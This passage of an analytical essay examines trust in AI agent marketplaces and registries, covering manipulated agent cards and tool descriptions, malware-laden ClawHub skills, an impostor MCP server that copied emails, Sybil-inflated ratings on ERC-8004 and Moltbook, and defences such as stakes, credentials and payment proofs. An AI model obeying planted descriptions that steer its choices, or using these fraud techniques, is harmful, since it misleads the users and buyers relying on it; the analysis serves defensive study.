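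Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering for suitable tools and then picking one at random. This removes the reward for persuasive wording among the tools that pass the filter, but it rewards false identities. If five honest carriers pass and a fraudster enters twenty names that also pass, the fraudster wins 80% of the draws.

### Screening agent cards

Manipulated descriptions exist outside the laboratory, though so far in small numbers. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million domains that found 310 valid A2A agent cards. Two people read them all and classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description directed readers to make that agent their top recommendation.

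Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then tested nine language models as screeners. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human readers, flagging 25 of the 28 bad cards and 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 bad cards, but also nearly half of the harmless ones. On 260 invented cards that used ten kinds of manipulation, detection rates ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

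A registry could use a screener like GPT-5.5 to decide which cards a person should read. If the registry rejected flagged cards automatically, it would shut out about one honest agent in twenty. The human readers judged only the text of the cards, so nobody knows how many of the 282 harmless-looking ones belong to agents that do what they promise. The study also did not test whether the bad cards would influence an agent's choice.

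### Malicious listings in marketplaces

Marketplaces for agent software have had more serious trouble. ClawHub distributes skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code, for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The security firm Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on the site and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Those 335 looked like ordinary tools, many of them for cryptocurrency or YouTube, but included instructions for the user to install malware presented as a prerequisite.

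Days later another firm, Snyk, reported on 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second site. It confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2%, compared with Koi's 12%. The firms examined different collections at different times with different methods, so neither figure is a reliable rate for all agent skills. ClawHub began to hide any skill that more than three users had reported, and later added automatic malware scans. The reporting rule works quickly, but a rival with four accounts could use it to hide a harmless skill.

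Popularity counts were no safer to rely on. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill on ClawHub and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on the site. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it.

Impostors have also copied MCP servers. Postmark, an email delivery company, had published the code for its server on GitHub. Someone outside the company put a copy on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to the publisher. Koi, which exposed it in September 2025, reported that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

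In February 2026 the security firm Straiker described a more elaborate imitation of a server that connects AI assistants to the Oura health-tracking ring. The attackers copied the genuine project using several fake GitHub accounts, named those accounts as contributors to a malicious version, and got that version listed in a public MCP directory.

### Which precedents fit

DNS poisoning is a poor model for any of these cases. A signature exposes a poisoned DNS answer, but it would not have exposed the problem on ClawHub, where users received exactly what the publishers had uploaded.

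The impostors are closer to typosquatters, who register names that people may confuse with better-known ones. Software registries have struggled with typosquatting for years. In 2016 the student Nikolai Tschacher reported that he had uploaded more than 200 harmless packages under misleading names to three registries. More than 17,000 computers ran them. Postmark's impostor didn't need a misspelling, because nobody had taken the obvious name on npm.

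Search spam is the closest parallel to manipulated descriptions. Early web search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so site owners filled their pages with popular search terms. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the same trick for tool descriptions. Google made rankings harder to manipulate by counting links from other sites, which site owners could not add by editing their own pages, but a market in paid links soon developed.

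Even established companies have benefited from manipulated search rankings. In the winter of 2010–11, the American department store J. C. Penney came first in Google's results for "dresses", "bedding" and many other terms. *The New York Times* found that thousands of paid links on unrelated sites had helped it rank so highly. The company denied authorising the links. Within days of the newspaper's inquiry, Google moved Penney's pages far down the results. Penney was a real shop using its own domain, so verifying its identity would not have revealed the problem. Google could respond only because it had evidence from outside Penney's pages and controlled the ranking.

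Attackers can also take over a genuine publisher's account on a software registry. In September 2025 an attacker tricked a well-known npm developer into revealing login details and published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. Projects that had pinned an earlier version, by recording exactly which one to install, did not receive the new code unless they updated during that time.

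The table compares four protections. "Namespace" here means a rule that only the holder of a domain or account can publish names under it.

| Attack | Signature | Namespace | Review | Pinning a known choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged DNS answer | Exposes it | No help by itself | No help | Exposes it, if the client kept the owner's key |
| Lookalike name | Verifies for the impostor too | Helps buyers who know the right domain | Can catch it | Protects repeat customers only |
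| Manipulated description | No help | No help | Catches some | Avoids a new search |
| Bad update from a real account | Helps only if the thief lacks the signing key | No help | Only if it covers every version | Protects until the next update |

Review is the only one of the four that examines content. It also takes the most work, and a reviewer of postmark-mcp's first version would have found nothing wrong. Pinning takes little work, but it can preserve a bad choice. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp at its sixteenth version and pinned it would have kept the spying code. Pinning is also harder for an agent that runs on someone else's server. The furniture maker can keep Northline's name and key from an earlier booking, but it can't stop Northline from changing the model behind its agent.

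### Does a verified publisher make a description trustworthy?

Verifying a publisher's identity gives its description some credibility, because the publisher then has something to lose. Customers can complain to it or sue it, and a registry can expel it. This argument is strong for a carrier with an established business under its own name, but weak for a domain registered last week for ten euros, which its owner can abandon after collecting one large deposit.

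The agent card survey suggests that checking a card's domain would filter out little. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected every card directly from the domain that published it, so the 28 suspicious or malicious cards would have passed such a check, just like the harmless ones. They conclude that signing cards and examining their text solve separate problems, because a correctly signed card can still be deceptive.

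Verification is most useful for claims about origin. GPT-4.1 favoured tools whose descriptions merely claimed that Google had made them. A client could prevent this by removing such claims and showing the model the verified domain in a separate field that the publisher can't edit.

For other claims, the purchasing agent needs confirmation from someone in a position to know. A licensing authority can confirm that Northline may carry goods by road, and an insurer can confirm that its cover is current. If they sign those statements, the purchasing agent can verify them without relying on Northline's description. Northline's promise to deliver by Friday is harder to confirm, because no authority records which carriers deliver on time.

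## Counting and rating AI agents

Northline's earlier customers know whether it delivers on time, and many of them will have booked through their own agents. Before the purchasing agent relies on their ratings, it needs to check how many separate customers wrote them and whether the booking agent now on offer is the one they rated.

### What to count

Suppose a logistics company runs ten thousand copies of one booking agent to serve ten thousand customers at once. This deceives nobody, because every copy uses the company's name and each customer deals with a single copy.

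Running many copies of an agent causes problems when each copy is counted separately. If a company runs ten thousand copies and a registry lets agents vote on its rules, the company has ten thousand votes. If each copy can review a warehouse or vouch for a newcomer, the company's opinion looks like ten thousand opinions. The company may not intend this; it may have programmed its agents only to rate every supplier after a job.

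The right unit depends on the purpose of the count.

| Purpose | What to count |
|---|---|
| Planning server capacity | Running copies |
| Shutting out a stolen key | Accounts |
| Estimating how many agents may make the same mistake | Models and their instructions |
| Votes, endorsements and competing offers | Principals |

A buyer comparing prices should also count companies under common control as one.

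### Different owners with the same model

Agents with different owners may still make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents check a carrier's insurance certificate and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five use the same model and always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

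Real agents fall in between. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which limits the benefit of using models from several companies.

Two owners whose agents run on the same model are still separate parties. Two rival shippers, for example, have separate interests, so each should have its own vote. But a review is evidence about a fact, so a reader should give the second shipper's review less weight if it probably repeats the errors of the first.

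An attacker can also take over agents that belong to other people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a kind of Sybil attack and cites an experiment by Cui and Du, in which a few agents under an attacker's control argued so confidently in a debate that the rest moved towards the attacker's answer. Counting owners would not reveal such an attack, because the agents still belong to different people.

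### Moltbook's missing owners

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and within days reported having 1.5 million agents. On 31 January the security company Wiz told the site that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents and could not check whether an account belonged to an AI.

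The ratio is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner has. Gal Nagli of Wiz told *Fortune* that he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that he had told his own agent to register a million. If the 1.5 million included all of those, the other owners averaged about 29 agents each. The number of owners is also uncertain, since one person could open several owner accounts.

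Most of the agents also wrote nothing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected fourteen days of posts and comments and found that 55,932 agents had written at least one. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the main sample, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

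Li concludes from the timing that one person ran all four accounts. But the four accounts' comments varied more than those of other accounts, which Li thinks could mean several operators or deliberately varied prompts. Language models make it easy to vary text, so similar wording is a weaker clue to a shared operator than it once was.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive describing it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents and labeled 206,839 of them, or 7%, human-verified. Owners claim their agents by posting on the social network X, so the check ties an agent to an X account, which is weaker than tying it to a person.

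### ERC-8004's registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, designed it for agents that have no existing reason to trust each other. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each has a number and labels for what it measures, such as uptime.
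- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a proof from secure hardware that a particular program ran.

The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found no working validation registry on any of them.

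| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

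A new wallet needs money for fees before it can post a rating, so Xiong and colleagues looked for the Sybils by tracing each reviewer's first funding back to its source. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same account. The largest groups also moved from agent to agent using the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

The percentages could overcount or undercount fraudsters. As in the airdrop investigations, strangers who fund their wallets through the same exchange can look like one party, while a careful attacker could fund each wallet separately and escape notice. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

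*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum all appeared within eight hours and belonged to 394 wallets. They later received 980 ratings. A single address wrote 645 of these, almost all about whether an agent was online or could be trusted. Liu attributes such ratings to automated monitoring services. A monitor that openly uses one address is not carrying out a Sybil attack, but averaging its checks with customers' opinions produces a meaningless score.

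Wallets also don't reliably identify owners. On Base, one account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Counting owners by their wallets at registration would have counted all those recipients as one owner.

### The price of a good score

The reputation registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a new wallet. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise the average to a threshold *τ* is

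*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

rounded up. A carrier with 20 ratings and an average of 85 needs 10 fake ratings to reach 90. A rating on Base costs about 0.27 cents in fees, so the whole set costs less than three cents. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs just one.

The deployed registry doesn't limit rating values to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Using the median instead would prevent this, because an attacker would need about half of all the ratings to control the result. But false names are so easy to create that an attacker could submit that many ratings without much difficulty.

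### A deposit for each agent

One proposal is to require a stake from each agent's owner. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) presents the agent platform of the same name as a safe and robust base for commercial use. One planned use of the platform's token was a refundable deposit for agents that join the network. In its blockchain directory, the Almanac, agents instead pay a small fee to register and have to renew regularly. Validators on the blockchain also stake tokens, but those stakes protect the ledger and don't compensate a customer whom an agent has cheated.

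Suppose a registry requires a stake of 500 euros and a fee of 1 euro for every name, including reviewers' names. A fraudster registers a hundred names. One is a carrier, and the other 99 pose as its satisfied customers. After two months the carrier takes a 30,000-euro deposit from a real customer and disappears. The stakes total 50,000 euros, so at 5% a year the fraudster loses 417 euros in interest over the two months and pays another 100 euros in fees.

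| | Gain from the deal | Stakes lost | Interest and fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry seizes only the carrier's stake | €30,000 | €500 | €517 | +€28,983 |
| Registry seizes all hundred stakes | €30,000 | €50,000 | €517 | −€20,517 |
| Buyer prepays no more than the carrier's stake | €500 | €500 | €517 | −€517 |

The stakes deter this fraud only if cheating costs more than it gains. That condition holds in the second row, but only because the registry has linked all hundred names to one owner, and with that information it could have rejected the fake reviews in the first place.

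Someone also has to prove the fraud. If the registry can prove it only half the time, seizing all the stakes still leaves the fraudster an expected profit of 4,483 euros. A blockchain can't verify whether twelve pallets arrived in Lyon, so the registry needs an arbitrator, whom the parties have to trust.

The third row needs no link between the names. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer puts at risk. The buyer can set that limit itself, provided the carrier reserves its stake for that one deal. If twenty customers each prepay 500 euros against the same 500-euro stake, the carrier can take 10,000 euros and lose only 500.

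Deposits also burden honest parties most. The logistics company would have to lock up 5 million euros for its ten thousand copies, a hundred times as much as the fraudster. A family haulier that wanted to take 30,000-euro deposits would have to stake the same amount, which costs 1,500 euros a year in interest. An insurer could post the stake for a smaller fee, but would first want to know who the haulier is. Requiring one deposit per principal rather than one per copy would spare the logistics company this expense, but the registry would again have to know the principals.

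### A verified person or firm behind each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that leads to information about it, such as its safety certificates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, adds ways to bind an agent's actions to a legal identity. With both, each of the logistics company's ten thousand copies would have its own identifier, but all would share one principal. A registry could shut down a single faulty copy and still give the company only one vote.

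Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address. This works only if a principal can't get many identities. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person only one. Companies are harder to limit because setting one up costs less than $100 in some American states, so a registry that gives each company one vote needs to check who ultimately owns each company.

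The person named in a credential must also be the one who controls the agent. People already sell credentials, as the black market for iris-scan accounts showed, and a fraudster could pay a hundred people to lend theirs. Chan's kind of binding partly deters this, because a person who has to answer for an agent's debts will want more money for lending their name. Each person also has only one credential to lose. But someone with no savings may accept the risk for little money, and the cheated customer can't recover 30,000 euros from them.

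A link to a real name threatens privacy because it could connect everything a person's agents buy, read or ask. Personhood credentials address this by giving each person a different pseudonym at each service, as Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers do. A registry can count people by their pseudonyms, but a cheated customer can't sue a pseudonym. A cheat who loses access to one registry could also start again at another. Reviewers and private buyers lose more privacy by disclosing their names than carriers do, since carriers normally trade under a public name. A registry could therefore require sellers to disclose their names and let buyers review under pseudonyms.

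Strict checks would exclude some people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Allowing several kinds of issuer would admit more of them, but a person could then collect one credential from each, so five issuers would allow five identities per person. That limit is still far better than Moltbook's. A registry could also leave registration open and require a credential only for voting, reviewing or taking large deposits.

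### Ratings with proof of payment

A third proposal is to accept ratings only from customers who can prove they paid. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but at most 0.6% of ratings on any of the three blockchains included it. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment that the x402 system uses, so they can't have paid any agent through x402.

In the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's job. The deployed version lets anyone except the agent's owner and appointed operators post a rating. The draft rule would have stopped strangers from slandering Northline, but a fraudster could still have authorised invented customers.

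Xiong and colleagues want every rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, which would eliminate most of the current ratings. But a payment is evidence of a real sale only if the payer and payee are separate parties. A fraudster can send the same 1,000 euros to its own carrier and back fifty times. At the fee of 1.7 cents in Ramji and colleagues' payment data, those hundred transfers would cost $1.70 and look like 50,000 euros of business. Giving larger payments more weight would therefore not solve the problem.

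Only the customer's rating shows whether the pallets arrived, and it is credible only if the customer is real. So proof of payment works best with a limit on ratings per verified principal.

Public payment records would also let competitors see which suppliers the furniture maker uses. Cryptographic proofs could confirm that a payment took place while hiding who made it, but they could also hide the payment trail investigators now use to find linked reviewers. A trusted third party, such as the payment provider, might have to check privately that the buyer and seller are unrelated.

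### When the agent changes

Even an honest record of an agent's behavior may be out of date, because the agent may have changed since. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that text files written by the owner set the beliefs, personality and posting rules of agents on Moltbook. An owner can change an agent's conduct by editing a few lines.

The company that supplies the model can change it too. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. Those models are out of date, but the case shows that a good record under one version may not carry over to the next, even when the product keeps its name.

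Ethereum's *ERC-8004* attaches ratings to an agent's token and lets the owner transfer that token or change the file it points to. A fraudster could therefore buy a well-rated token and put a different agent behind it. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers in the weeks after the first 10,000 registrations. Many may have been handovers from platforms to their users, but the transfer record alone doesn't distinguish these from sales of a reputation.

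Zhang and colleagues object that EigenTrust and similar systems don't deal with an agent's code being replaced. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain, which would let a buyer notice when the code changed. Noticing changes is harder if the agent calls a model on another company's servers, because the model can change while the agent's own code stays the same.

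Resetting an agent's record after every change would let owners whitewash a bad record with a trivial edit. It would also punish owners who fix faults. But carrying the whole record forward can hide a new version's faults. Suppose Northline's old agent made 4 mistakes in 400 bookings, and its new version has made 2 in its first 10. The combined error rate is only 1.5%. The new version's own rate is 20%, but ten bookings are too few for a reliable estimate.

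A compromise is to count the old record as if it were smaller. If the buyer treats it as worth 20 bookings with the same 1% error rate, the estimate is

(20 × 0.01 + 2) / (20 + 10) ≈ 7.3%

Choosing 20 means judging how much of the old agent remains in the new one. The number should be higher when the greeting changes than when the model changes.

A refund that Northline refused to pay belongs in a different record. Whether a company returns deposits and sends the trucks it promised depends mainly on the people who run it, so that part of a rating should attach to the principal and remain when the software changes. Errors in reading weights or addresses depend more on the model and its instructions, so they should attach to the version that made them. The purchasing agent could also test a new version by requesting quotes on old shipments for which the purchasing agent already has the correct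 weights and prices. This would reveal careless errors but not a plan to steal a large deposit, since a carrier with such a plan can still answer every test question correctly.
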